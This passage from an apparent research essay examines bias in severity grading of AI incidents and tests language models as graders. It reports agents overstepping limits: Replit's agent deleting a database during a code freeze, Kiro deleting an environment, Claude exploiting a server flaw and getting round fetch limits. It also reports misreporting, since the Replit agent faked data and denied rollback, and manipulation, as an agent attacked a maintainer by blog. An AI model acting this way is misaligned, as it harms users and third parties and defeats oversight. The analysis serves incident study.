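If σ were one point, the average gain would be zero for an incident with a single post, 1.16 points for one with five posts, and 1.87 points for one with 20.

This possible effect has not been measured, and it is probably smaller in practice. Posts about a viral event often contain the same screenshot, so their errors are not independent. If the errors correlate at 0.75, the gain halves. Opus 4.6 also gave very consistent scores when it scored the same post three times, so most of the variation would have to come from differences between posts. Some of those differences are real, since the highest-scored post may be the one with the fullest transcript.

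The rule also affects few incidents. The 895 posts produced 698 incidents, so 197 posts were additional reports of an incident already counted. Yue's case accounts for 111 of these, and eight other much-reported incidents account for 41. Even if each of the remaining 45 belonged to a different incident, at least 644 incidents had only one qualifying post. The effect is therefore unlikely to distort the overall distribution of scores much, but it could distort a comparison between a famous incident and an obscure one.

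Repeated reporting can also make an incident more likely to reach the threshold of 5. With σ again at one point, and ignoring rounding, a post about an incident with a true score of 4 has a 16% chance of scoring 5 or more. The chance that at least one post scores that high is 58% with five independent posts and 97% with 20. Choosing the original report to represent the incident would not prevent this, because the threshold would already have excluded an original that scored 4.

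Publicity can inflate the number of recorded incidents as well as their scores. The researchers split one group of five posts about the coding platform Replit into five incidents, although they describe one post as a round-up of several events and two others as later reports of deletions that earlier posts had covered. The OECD's monitor also has an entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, for news coverage of the Observatory's July total, and the OECD labels it as a separate incident.

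### How hindsight gets into written accounts

The accounts that coders read may already contain hindsight bias. Von der Beck, Aileen Oeberst and others looked for it in German Wikipedia articles related to 33 events, including elections, sports results and disasters (von der Beck, 2018, *I knew it all along*). They compared three versions of each article: the last one before the event, the first one after it, and the one online eight weeks later. Ten coders rated how strongly each version suggested that a particular event was likely to happen.

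Only the disaster articles became more suggestive, and only in the version from eight weeks later. This result is tentative because the sample included just six disasters. Openly hindsight-based phrases, such as calling an event no surprise, were rare throughout.

The article on the Fukushima nuclear plant changed in this way without such phrases. After the 2011 disaster, editors added risks of the reactor type that were known before the disaster but missing from the article. A coder needs those facts to judge potential severity. But writers may look less hard for facts that pointed the other way, such as safety features that usually worked. An editor who checked every sentence for accuracy and neutral wording would not notice what was missing.

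In a laboratory experiment, 176 people read the same eleven invented newspaper articles about a dam in Spain, and some also learned that the dam had collapsed. After reading about Wikipedia's rules, they all wrote Wikipedia-style articles, which raters scored for how strongly they suggested a disaster. The average score was 2.49 out of 5 when the writers knew of the collapse and 1.92 when they did not. Writing in groups of three made no difference, which is discouraging for databases that rely on several editors to cancel out each other's biases.

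The raters may have shown hindsight bias themselves if an article mentioned the collapse. Von der Beck answers that their ratings tracked how likely the writers thought the disaster had been. But knowing about the collapse raised both the ratings and the writers' estimates, so the two would be somewhat correlated even if the raters were biased.

In a further experiment, people who learned of an accident at a Russian hydroelectric plant and then read the accident's Wikipedia article judged it more inevitable than people who had only learned of it (*d* = 0.62). The differences in judged likelihood and foreseeability were not statistically significant. No group read an unbiased article of the same length, so part of the effect may come from reading more about the accident.

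This evidence applies best to AI incidents that ended in serious harm. A viral reply that hurt nobody has little in common with a dam collapse, and articles on the other kinds of event did not become more suggestive. Editorial rules or collaboration may also reduce hindsight bias, judging by the title of a later paper by Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2020), *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias*.

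### Why famous events may seem worse

Young, Norman and Humphreys (2008), in *Medicine in the Popular Press*, tested whether diseases that are often in the news seem more serious. They paired five such diseases, including SARS and avian flu, with five that newspapers seldom mentioned, matching each pair as closely as they could on symptoms, fatality and transmission. Students rated the seriousness of each disease from 1 to 10.

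| Group | Often in the news | Seldom in the news |
|---|---|---|
| 52 psychology undergraduates | 7.8 | 6.66 |
| 43 first-year medical students | 7.98 | 6.68 |

The researchers gave twelve graduate students descriptions of each pair of diseases without the names and asked which disease was worse. The students chose the one that was seldom in the news 78% of the time, which is evidence against the possibility that the press covers worse diseases more.

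The gaps are 13% and 14% of the scale, or a little over half a grade on a five-grade scale. This is similar to the effect of a bad outcome in the experiments on outcome bias. A coder who grades both a notorious chatbot reply and an obscure one might make an error of this size, although nobody in this study graded AI incidents.

Estimates of how many people would catch each disease did not differ significantly between the two sets. Fame may therefore change how bad the consequences seem more than how likely they seem, as Dillon suggested near misses do.

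Reading facts about symptoms, spread and deaths reduced the gap in seriousness ratings among the undergraduates but did not eliminate it. The same facts made no significant difference to the medical students' ratings. Young and colleagues suggest that these students already knew much of the information. If so, their results are more worrying, because that knowledge had not protected them from the effect.

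The researchers could not assign fame at random, which is an important limit of the study. Someone who has never heard of tularemia may choose a rating near the middle of the scale, which would produce a gap even if news coverage had no effect on ratings of the famous diseases. AI incident coders have a report to read for every case, so they should be less vulnerable to this problem than students who saw only a name, provided the reports on obscure incidents are as informative as those on famous ones.

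### Three viral chatbot cases

Shaffer Shane and colleagues list several chatbot incidents they considered viral. Three involve Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, and one involves ChatGPT. Reuters reported on a lawsuit that appears to concern the ChatGPT case. The lawsuit alleges that a chatbot validated a user's paranoid beliefs before a murder-suicide. The table below compares this case with two of the Grok incidents.

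The Observatory's scores for these cases must be between 5 and 7, because 5 was the minimum for inclusion and the only 8 went to a coding agent. The grades in the other two columns come from applying each scale's wording to the facts the researchers give, and are not published ratings.

| Chatbot output | Posts scoring 5 or more | Harm described | Observatory score | CSET, first taxonomy | MIT, direct severity |
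|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT reinforced paranoid delusions | 4 in one day | Murder-suicide, alleged | 5 to 7 | Severe | High for injury or death |
| Grok denied posts about Gaza and Israel | 5 over 5 days | None | 5 to 7 | Negligible | Negligible or low |
| Grok made up payment confirmations | 4 over 11 days | None | 5 to 7 | Negligible or Minor | Negligible or low |

The Observatory put an alleged murder-suicide in the same narrow range as a false payment confirmation because its score measures how well a post documents scheming. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the chatbot understood it was doing anything wrong, which weakens the case as an example of scheming, however severe the outcome. On the CSET and MIT scales, a coder who accepted the allegation would rank the case far above the other two.

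The incidents that get the most attention are also not always the most harmful. Yue's lost emails produced 112 qualifying posts, 28 times as many as the ChatGPT case. But these counts are a poor measure of total coverage, because they include only posts on X with an image or a link to a conversation, and a lawsuit seldom gives people a screenshot of a chat to share.

None of this is evidence that attention biased a grade. The three chatbot outputs had almost the same number of posts, so comparing them can't establish whether scores rise with publicity, and their exact scores could differ by up to two points. A useful comparison would need many pairs of similar outputs, one famous and one obscure, graded by the same coders.

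### When attention lowers a grade

Going viral could also make an output seem less serious. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron sent news headlines about corporate wrongdoing to 607 people's phones over 15 days. The next day, participants rated false headlines they had seen before alongside new ones. They rated the repeated wrongdoings slightly less unethical, at 79.40 versus 80.85 on a scale from 0 to 100. *The Moral Repetition Effect* found the same pattern in seven earlier experiments with 3,301 participants. The proposed explanation is that people get less angry each time they read the same description.

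Pillai and colleagues chose at random which headlines each person saw repeatedly, so their study is better evidence about the effect of repetition than the comparison of diseases is. But the effect is tiny and would be less than a tenth of a grade on a five-grade scale. A viral chatbot reply also tends to come with new jokes and outrage each time it appears, which could keep people angry for longer than repeats of the same text message would.

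Repetition also made the false headlines seem more true. It could therefore make the evidence look stronger and the behaviour milder on a score like the Observatory's, and the two errors might partly cancel out.

Humour may affect ratings more than repetition does. People often share a chatbot's mistake because it is funny, and a coder who first saw it as a meme may find it hard to take seriously. The Observatory scores jokes 0 unless there is credible evidence, but the low-cost model that first sorts the posts treats jokes about AI behaviour as a low risk signal. A real malfunction that spreads mainly as a joke could be filtered out at that stage, although the model is instructed to keep borderline posts.

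Other viral replies score low because they are outside the Observatory's subject. Under its instructions, ordinary errors and complaints of political bias score 1, however much harm they do. Richards and colleagues mention a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet. If the chatbot showed no signs of deception or disobedience, its advice would probably count as an ordinary error and score 1, even though a vulnerable person who followed it could become seriously ill.

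## Case reports of AI agents that were stopped or did little harm

A case report can show how someone justified a severity grade, such as by the damage done, what might have happened, or how the system behaved. The four cases below can't measure outcome bias, because each had only one ending and there is no record of how the same graders would have judged a different one. They can test the simpler claim that AI agents that do little harm get low grades. All four are AI incidents, so they don't require extrapolating from medicine or aviation. But the grades came from companies, officials and language models, and none came from a trained person applying a severity scale.

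### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live production database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, and made up data, according to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025). Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. A later post in the data of Shaffer Shane and colleagues, apparently about the same event, mentions the records of more than 1,200 executives.

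Nothing stopped the deletion, but a rollback restored the data, according to a later post by Lemkin that the news site LatestLY reproduces. The agent had said a rollback was impossible, and Lemkin got his data back only by trying one anyway. Recovery seems to have been possible by design. The Stack quotes text stating that a rollback covers "any database changes", and California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups.

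The actual harm was the disruption and the work of recovery. In the credible worse outcome, Lemkin would have believed the agent and given up on recovering his data. Even then, he probably would have got it back soon, because Masad saw his posts within days and knew about the backups. A user with fewer followers might have waited longer for that help.

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never be possible. He also said there were backups, so he can't have been rating a permanent loss. He seems to have objected that an agent in development could delete production data at all, which is a judgment about potential harm. That reading fits the changes he announced, which Fortune lists as automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not touch live code.

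The OECD's monitor labels the event an incident and gives no severity number. Its machine-written explanation cites "permanent data loss", although the entry is dated a day after Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked. The event would still count as an incident if the explanation were corrected, because even a temporary loss of the database disrupted his work. But a severity grade based on that explanation would be too high.

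California Insider also describes Lemkin as unable to roll back the changes. A coder who relied on that article would have read a different ending to the event than one who relied on LatestLY. Incident databases lack comparisons of the same event with different endings, and these two articles nearly provide one. They would make a poor experiment because they differ in other ways, but they show that a false report of the outcome can sway coders.

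The agent itself gave the most extreme grade. Tom's Hardware reports that when prompted to score its own behavior, it gave itself 95 out of 100 on a "data catastrophe scale". The number is easy to quote, but it measures nothing because the scale has no definitions.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, the software involved in Summer Yue's case, proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

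The agent could have harmed matplotlib or Shambaugh. A human has to accept each change to matplotlib, and that rule kept the agent's code out, as intended. Nothing stopped the agent's blog post. Its effect depended on whether readers believed it, and Shambaugh was fortunate to have his own blog, a public record of the exchange, and reporters who wanted to talk to him.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent. These comments generally appeared where people had linked directly to the agent's post, and less often where they had read his account or the full exchange. This is his impression of his own case, but it suggests that the reputational harm was real and that how bad the event looked depended on which account people read first.

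The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written. It took the article down and admitted that an AI tool had fabricated them. The false quotations added to the harm, but they came from a different system and publisher, so a coder should record them as a separate incident.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues seem to overstate the danger when they write that the agent threatened to harm an important piece of infrastructure. The proposed change was minor, and Shambaugh reports that the maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they would have rejected it no matter who sent it. It is more plausible that the agent could have done more harm to Shambaugh himself. Its anonymous operator left it running for six days after the attack, according to a later post by Shambaugh copied on Longterm Wiki, and it could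 have published more about him in that time. Shambaugh also warns of agents carrying out blackmail on a large scale. That is a reason to worry about future agents, but it shouldn't raise the severity rating of this incident unless this agent had found something to blackmail him with.

The Loss of Control Observatory gave the case 8 out of 9, the highest score in its first study. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their concern is mainly about the agent's conduct. It took several steps towards a goal, tried to manipulate a person into giving way, and acted outside its instructions. They also cite material harm to Shambaugh. The case was unusually well documented, which raises the score.

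Shambaugh had thought it entirely possible that a person told the agent to attack him. The researchers concluded otherwise, partly because the operator shared the agent's standing instructions, which did not call for such behavior. That evidence deserves some caution, because an operator who had ordered the attack would have had good reason to leave that out. If a person did order it, the conduct rated 8 was partly human, though the harm to Shambaugh was the same.

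The study doesn't include the Observatory's separate harm score for this case. Based on the harm scale's wording, the case would probably score somewhere in the middle, because one person's reputation was damaged and he needed more than routine work to respond.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon

Kiro is Amazon's agentic coding tool. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud unit, AWS, let it make changes to a system that customers used. It decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters summarized in February 2026.

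Nobody stopped this agent in time, but the harm was narrower than "a 13-hour AWS outage" suggests. Amazon says that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that helps customers track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. The Decoder adds that the region was in mainland China. The length of an outage is a poor guide to its severity. PocketOS's outage lasted 30 hours, only a little more than twice as long, but it took down the whole company.

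It is unclear why the damage was limited to one service. Amazon blames a misconfigured role, and the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The permissions may still not have extended beyond Cost Explorer, or the engineer may just have been working on it at the time. If the role could reach a service that other companies run their own systems on, the same action could have caused losses far greater than in the Replit case. Otherwise, 13 hours without cost reports was close to the worst credible outcome.

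Amazon called the event "extremely limited" and attributed it to user error, "not AI". The second claim is about cause and has no bearing on severity. It is also a false choice, because an engineer can grant too much access and an agent can then misuse it. GeekWire points out that Amazon sells such tools to its customers, so it has a commercial reason to blame user error.

The same statement separates actual from potential harm more clearly than anything else in the four cases. Amazon says it added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems, "not because the event had a big impact". It says it reviews incidents regardless of their effect on customers, to fix problems before the potential impact grows. A company defending its reputation would say this, but the peer review is a real change, and it would be odd to require it after an event that did not matter.

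Shaffer Shane and colleagues list the case under real-world harms as a 13-hour outage of "AWS infrastructure" and note that the full details aren't public. They don't report its individual score, but it must be between 5 and 7 because only the matplotlib case scored higher.

The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon told journalists that the second incident did not touch a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if something went wrong elsewhere in the company. An incident database could easily omit an event like that, since it would have had no effect on customers.

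### Anthropic's October 2026 report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of action that its Claude models took on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages.

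A false homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted through a web form drew the most attention. In an automated test on July 18, the model was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions banned several kinds of action, including anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site contained no description.

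Police safeguards flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached the unit that vets tips, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The safeguards therefore worked as designed, although they belonged to the police, not Anthropic. Nobody has published what triggered the flag. The model had left the name and contact fields empty, which may have helped. If it did, we can't infer much from this one success about how the safeguards would handle a more complete tip.

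The tip did almost no harm. In the plausible worse outcome, investigators would have read it and spent time on it, but it named nobody and gave them no one to call back, so hours of wasted work seem much more likely than a wrongful arrest. On another page, the same test could have produced a tip naming a real person. That possibility concerns the danger of the testing process, and a coder should keep it separate from the potential severity of this one submission.

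One of the less publicized actions may have had more potential for harm than the false murder tip. The model could run commands on a university's server, which might have let it damage whatever else was stored there, and the published accounts mention no barrier that prevented this. It apparently used the access only for the scientific analysis it was working on. Coverage still centered on the murder tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) both led with it.

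The Straits Times also appears to have wrongly listed the White House among the organizations affected. According to Anthropic's report, the company briefed the White House about the cases. A coder with only the news story could reasonably grade the event a level or two higher than the facts support.

### Harm, danger and conduct in the reactions to the tip

Anthropic described the cases as having "minimal real-world impact", but it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". These reactions don't seem inconsistent if they were responses to different things.

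"Minimal real-world impact" is a grade of actual harm, and it seems right for the tip. Anthropic also called the behaviors "significantly less severe from an alignment and security perspective" than incidents it had reported in July and September, which is mostly a comparison of conduct. It had justified its view of those earlier incidents' severity by citing conduct rather than damage, noting that the models had stuck to the exercises they were given, had not worked with other agents and had not hidden evidence of what they did. In the case of the tip, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, which also lowers the severity grade for conduct.

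The suspension of internet access is a response to the harm that later tests could do, and it is to last until Anthropic has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. The tip went unnoticed for 72 days, which was good evidence that the monitoring did not. The suspension does not show that Anthropic privately thought the past events were grave, because cutting off access for a while may be an easy precaution and the involvement of government agencies may have added some pressure.

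The police's complaint about the delay is a criticism of the company's conduct. Anthropic found the tip after 72 days and reported it to the police nine days later, on October 7. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's own report gives the date as October 8, which would make the gap ten days. The delay also bears on potential harm. If the tip had reached detectives, they would have had it for nearly three months with no warning that it was false, whereas faster detection might have limited the damage.

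The police also said that their safeguards "do not diminish the seriousness" of an AI system posing as someone with knowledge of a homicide. On that view, the good outcome shouldn't lower the severity rating, but the statement doesn't establish how high the rating should be. An act can be of a serious kind even when the harm it could credibly have caused is modest, as seems to have been the case here.

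Anthropic and Amazon each rated an event it was responsible for, and outsiders lack the logs to check the ratings. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it underscored the need for independent verification.

### The four cases compared

| Case | Actual harm | Barrier that worked | Design or chance | Coverage | Recorded grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
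| Replit | Disruption; data recovered | Rollback | Design, but the user had to disbelieve the agent | Wide, and still drawing posts months later | OECD: incident, severity missing. Observatory: 5 to 7, inferred |
| Matplotlib | One man's reputation and time | Human review of code; none for the blog post | Design for the code; partly chance for the reputation | Press and six qualifying posts on X | Observatory: 8 of 9. Harm score missing |
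| Kiro | One service in one region down for 13 hours | None known | Unclear | Financial Times, Reuters and technology press | Observatory: 5 to 7, inferred. Harm score missing |
| Anthropic, police tip | Almost none | Police spam safeguard | Design, but not the developer's | International, mostly about the tip | Company: "minimal" impact. Numerical grade missing |

The table does not cover grades in MIT's tracker or the AI Incident Database, either of which may include some of these events.

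The matplotlib case scored higher than every other incident in the Observatory's study, including some with much heavier losses. If people underrate agents that do little harm, it should have scored low. In one of the more harmful incidents, a coding agent deleted an entire production infrastructure that held two and a half years of student submissions. In another, an agent told to clear a cache wiped a user's entire drive, and years of photographs and client work may be permanently lost. Both incidents must have scored 7 or less.

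This is weaker evidence against the claim than it looks, because the score measures evidence of scheming, not harm. Shaffer Shane and colleagues observe that the more severe harms in their data are hard to attribute to scheming and may result from limited ability. An agent that wipes a drive because it misread an instruction is therefore meant to score lower than one that wages a deliberate campaign against a maintainer.

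The Replit case is weaker evidence against outcome bias than it first seems. The data was recovered, but the OECD's stated reason for its rating describes grave harm because it treats the loss as permanent. The rating therefore still followed an outcome, though the OECD had the outcome wrong. Masad's "unacceptable" is a better counterexample, since he knew about the backups and still judged the event harshly.

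So people sometimes judge an agent harshly even when it did little harm. In those cases, the agent had attacked a critic, given false assurances or posed as a witness, which would look like malice or dishonesty in a person. Kiro did nothing like that, and much of the argument about it was over whether to blame the tool or the engineer.

Some of that extra severity is justified. In the weighted sum for potential severity, conduct is evidence about the probabilities, because an agent that ignores a code freeze is more likely to ignore the next instruction. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the possible loss, which depends on what the agent can reach. The matplotlib agent behaved alarmingly but could do little to the library without a human's approval. Kiro's behavior sounds unremarkable, but the little that is public about its permissions is more worrying. When access matters more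 than conduct, a coder who grades by how disturbing the behavior sounds will tend to rank these two in the wrong order.

None of the four cases shows a halted event graded clearly too low, but they are a biased sample because all of them became famous. The false tip sat among the spam on a police website for 72 days without anyone at Anthropic or the police department knowing. The Kiro outage became public about two months late, through people who talked to a newspaper. Neither event had a public grade before then, and an agent's mistake that a filter catches and no one later reviews would never get one.

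## Tests of language models as severity coders

The Loss of Control Observatory could not have paid people to score 183,420 posts, and MIT grades incidents with a language model for much the same reason. Mylius expected incident reports to increase, perhaps dramatically. He also wanted to be able to regrade the whole database whenever the categories changed, so that researchers could compare incidents that people had coded under different systems. But a bias in the model affects every grade in the database, rather than only the incidents one lenient person would have coded.

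### What MIT's pipeline hides from the model

The version of the tool that Mylius described in April 2025 sent each incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice. In the first call, the model read the reports, summarised the incident, listed the reported harms and classified the risks. In the second, it graded the severity of the harms from that structured list alone. Mylius kept the original reports out of the second call because their commentary had contributed to misclassifications.

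Other experiments suggest this was a sensible precaution. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) gave models short emotional stories and then asked whether the actions in 500 unrelated everyday situations were good, acceptable or wrong. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones made the small model Qwen3-4B over 15 percentage points more likely, on average, to answer "It's wrong". GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, barely changed. Unrelated stories may have just as little effect on the models that databases now use, but commentary about the incident itself could influence them more.

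A model can also learn from commentary what other people think. For example, a news story about a viral chatbot reply often reports that thousands of people condemned it. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for twelve biases in models that act as judges, though outcome bias was not one of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.2 for overall susceptibility, compared with 35.2 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Claude's score for bandwagon bias, a pull towards the majority's view, was 19.5, higher than its overall score.

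In the second call of MIT's pipeline, the model sees the outcome but not the commentary. For the Summer Yue inbox incident, the list of harms would probably include the hundreds of deleted emails but not the ignored instruction or the failed commands from her phone. This works for tracking actual severity, but a similar pipeline for potential severity would give low grades to events that were stopped, even if the model had no outcome bias.

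The first call's input still includes the commentary, so an article with an alarmed tone could lead the model to add a harm to the list or make one sound worse. The second call cannot correct these errors.

### How closely models agree with people

Mylius's spot checks suggested gaps of one or two grades in about 20% of incidents. These gaps were more common in categories that depend on interpreting words than in those that depend on numbers. A few incidents differed by much more, which he partly attributed to thin or inconsistent reports. He did not report how often the model's grades were too high or too low, so the 20% estimate is compatible with a model that grades stopped events too low.

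MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more formal pilot study. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents, graded each incident in the tracker's ten original harm categories, and then settled their differences to produce consensus grades. MIT compared the grades from eight language models with these.

The two reviewers' severity grades agreed at a weighted kappa of 0.31 before they discussed the cases. Weighted kappa corrects for chance like ordinary kappa, but it weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of three grades counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Several models reached 0.31 or more without any change to their instructions, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 exceeded it by the widest margins.

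Matching a kappa of 0.31 is a low bar. It comes from 100 grades but only ten incidents, and most harm categories don't apply to most incidents, so a few disagreements about those that do can lower kappa sharply. MIT plans a larger study. It will also set aside some human-reviewed incidents for checking, because it had refined its instructions for another of the tracker's scales on the same ten incidents it used to test them.

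Shaffer Shane and colleagues found higher weighted kappas in the Observatory's test of nine models on 52 posts, in which Claude Opus 4.6 did best. The set included both examples of the behaviours they were looking for and posts with no sign of them. Two experts scored every post, and the researchers usually used the average of the two scores as the consensus.

Mengesha and colleagues ran a simpler test, in which people and Claude 3.5 Haiku decided whether incidents matched a question about injuries from driverless cars. They call it a sanity check because it had few raters.

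| Test | Judgment | Kappa between people | Kappa between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT pilot | Severity of harm, ten incidents | 0.31 | 0.31 or more for several models |
| Observatory | Evidence and seriousness of scheming, 52 posts | 0.70 | 0.77 for the best model |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Whether an incident matched the question | 0.56 | 0.69 |

It would be easy to conclude from the Observatory's figures that Opus 4.6 was better than the experts. But the researchers compared the model with an average of two people, and averaging cancels some of each person's error. Suppose a third expert, as reliable as the other two and with independent errors, had scored the same posts. If *r* is the kappa between any two experts, the third expert's expected kappa with the average of the others is

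2*r* / (1 + (1 + *r*)/2)

When *r* is 0.70, this is 0.76. Opus 4.6 therefore did about as well as another expert would have. This may slightly overstate its performance, because the researchers chose it as the best of nine models using the same posts on which they measured its performance.

The Observatory's models also gave nearly the same scores when they rated a post again, with self-consistency between 0.81 and 0.98. That rules out much random error, but a model that always grades stopped events too low could also score high on self-consistency. In MIT's pilot, Haiku 4.5 was among the best at matching the human severity grades but had the lowest self-consistency of the eight models, averaging 69% across all the tracker's scales.

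### Why a biased model can look better than an unbiased one

The human coders in MIT's pilot and the Observatory's test read accounts that generally included the outcome, so the benchmark ratings include any outcome bias they had, and a model that avoids this bias scores lower. In the earlier example of ten incidents that all deserve a 4, a model that shared the coders' bias would have a weighted kappa of 1 with them, while a model that correctly gave every incident a 4 would have a weighted kappa of 0, no better than chance.

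The penalty for being unbiased is smaller when the incidents are more varied. Suppose two incidents deserve each grade from 1 to 5. In each pair, one ended badly and the other was stopped, and people grade the stopped one a point too low unless it is already a 1. The unbiased model then has a weighted kappa of 0.90, while the biased one still has 1. With ten or even 52 cases and ordinary human error, that gap is too small to tell the two models apart reliably, but anyone choosing on agreement alone would still tend to pick the biased one.

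### Telling a model how the story ended

A better test gives models the same case with different endings, or with none. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) did this with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, repeating an experiment that Kneer and Skoczeń had run on people. Each model estimated the probability of a bad outcome, was told that the story had ended neutrally or badly, and then rated probability, recklessness, negligence, blame and punishment. In the original experiment, a bad ending raised people's ratings of negligence, blame and punishment, even though they had just estimated its probability.

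*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) describes the models' effects as much larger than people's. Part of the difference may come from the measure of effect size, Cohen's *d*. Almeida and colleagues observe that models tend to exaggerate human effects partly because their answers vary less, which makes *d* larger. All four models are also about three years old.

Current models did much better on a simpler task. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In one session, a model estimated how likely an outcome was without being told what happened. In another, it was told that the outcome had occurred and asked to ignore this and predict from the situation alone. The task resembles the one in Fischhoff's second experiment, where people overestimated what they would have known.

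Jhang formally tested four set-ups for hindsight bias: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two levels of reasoning effort. In all four, the average estimate moved slightly away from the known outcome, the reverse of hindsight bias. The models may have overcorrected, but Jhang does not identify a cause. Jhang also notes that the models could have seen the situations before, since the items are public.

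Estimates rose by 3.93 percentage points in Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.85 in Gemini 3.8 Flash at the higher setting when Jhang asked the same retrospective question without the instruction to set the outcome aside. Even without the instruction, Jhang's figures imply that Sonnet's estimates were at most about two points higher than when it did not know the outcome. The average rise among Fischhoff's students, who read different material, was 10.8 points.

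Jhang's null result is good news for databases that use recent models, but only for the part of potential severity that depends on probability. The models Jhang tested did not grade harm or judge anyone's conduct, and the situations were much shorter than an incident report. Jhang also cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues that found shifts consistent with hindsight bias when models judged clinical timelines. An incident report is more like a clinical timeline than a one-line situation, so I would not assume the null result applies to incident reports.

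### Luck in the lessons that models write

Nakayashiki tested whether chance affects what models conclude from an event. The experiment used 256 invented worlds, each with a routine task, such as sending invoices, and two tools that could do it. In a log, the better tool had worked 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. In a scripted run, an agent chose one of the tools, and Nakayashiki set the outcome to either success or temporary failure. A model then read the run and wrote a lesson for the future.

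A new session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run. It received the log, the previous run's result, and either the lesson or an irrelevant note. Since both groups of sessions received the result, any difference between them came from the lesson.

In a sample task, the better tool had worked 202 times out of 240, so another failure would lower its success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8% and should hardly affect which tool a model chooses. But after a chance failure of the better tool, models that read the lesson chose the worse tool in 11.6% of runs, compared with 0.4% for models that read the irrelevant note.

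The effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one, and the effect was small in Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The other six models account for most of the average effect. The table shows how often they chose the worse tool after such a failure, including results for two changes to the lesson-writing instructions.

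| Model | Standard lesson | Lesson after a reminder to judge the decision | Lesson from one instruction for both outcomes | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
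| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| All eleven models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The standard instructions, taken from an existing memory system for agents, differ by outcome. After a failure, they tell the model to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it next time, which presupposes that something was wrong with the run. Nakayashiki suggests this as a possible cause but did not test it separately. The question "What went wrong?" on an incident form carries the same presupposition.

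The reminder was to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand. The single instruction used the same wording after successes and failures and allowed the answer that nothing needed to change. Both helped on average, but neither helped much with Mistral Large 4, so the maintainers of an incident database would have to test such wording on the model they use. Nakayashiki tested both only on failures that were pure chance. They might also stop a model from using real information from an outcome, such as what the deletion of a database reveals about permissions.

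The lessons had about four times as much effect in worlds where the logs did not include a statement that failures were independent. In those worlds a failure could indicate a continuing fault, so avoiding the tool is easier to defend. This fits the suspicion that endings sway coders most when reports are vague, but Nakayashiki compared different worlds and did not set out to test the effect of the statement.

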